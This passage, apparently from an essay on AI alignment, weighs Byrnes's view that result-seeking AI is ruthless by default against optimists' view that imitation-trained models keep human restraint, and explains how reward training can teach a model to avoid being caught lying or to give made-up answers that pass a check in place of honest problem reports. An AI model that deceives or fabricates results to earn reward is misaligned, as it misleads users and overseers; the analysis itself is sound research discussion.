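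Byrnes thinks a system that imitates people inherits ordinary human restraint, while one whose algorithm looks for any means that works is ruthless by default. Given a reward meant to teach it that lying is bad, the ruthless system learns that getting caught lying is bad. Byrnes believes that current language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, so he doesn't expect them to be ruthless. He expects this to change when developers build systems that can go far beyond human knowledge, whether through a new kind of AI or by altering language models until they make full use of the pursuit of results.

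Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world, to see whether they develop new sciences as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. Keeping the ideas that worked could let the process continue, but each century less of the models' behavior would come from the human text they started with.

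A reader arguing the optimists' side in the comments replied that a system can pursue results and still have human-like goals if its developers build it on a model that imitates people. People invent things by pursuing results, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A language model that has absorbed something like those instincts might apply them when it decides what to learn next. The reader added that developers increasingly use reward training to make language models, which weakens Byrnes's claim about where the models' abilities come from. The reader was still less hopeful than the optimists, and thought developers could probably build something able to fill the box but would likely make it ruthless by accident.

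According to the formula for reward training, habits persist when they don't reduce the reward, which fits the finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models only slightly worse at predicting people on average. Restraint that does reduce the reward becomes exponentially less likely as the difference in reward grows, which fits the results from the four pairs of models. Optimists can therefore be right about most of an agent's behavior while Byrnes is right about the situations where breaking a rule increases the reward.

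Developers partly control how often training rewards a made-up answer over an honest one. In the data-entry task, a made-up answer passes the check, while an honest note about the empty file may not. According to the formula, if both earned the same reward, training would leave the original model's preference for reporting the problem unchanged.
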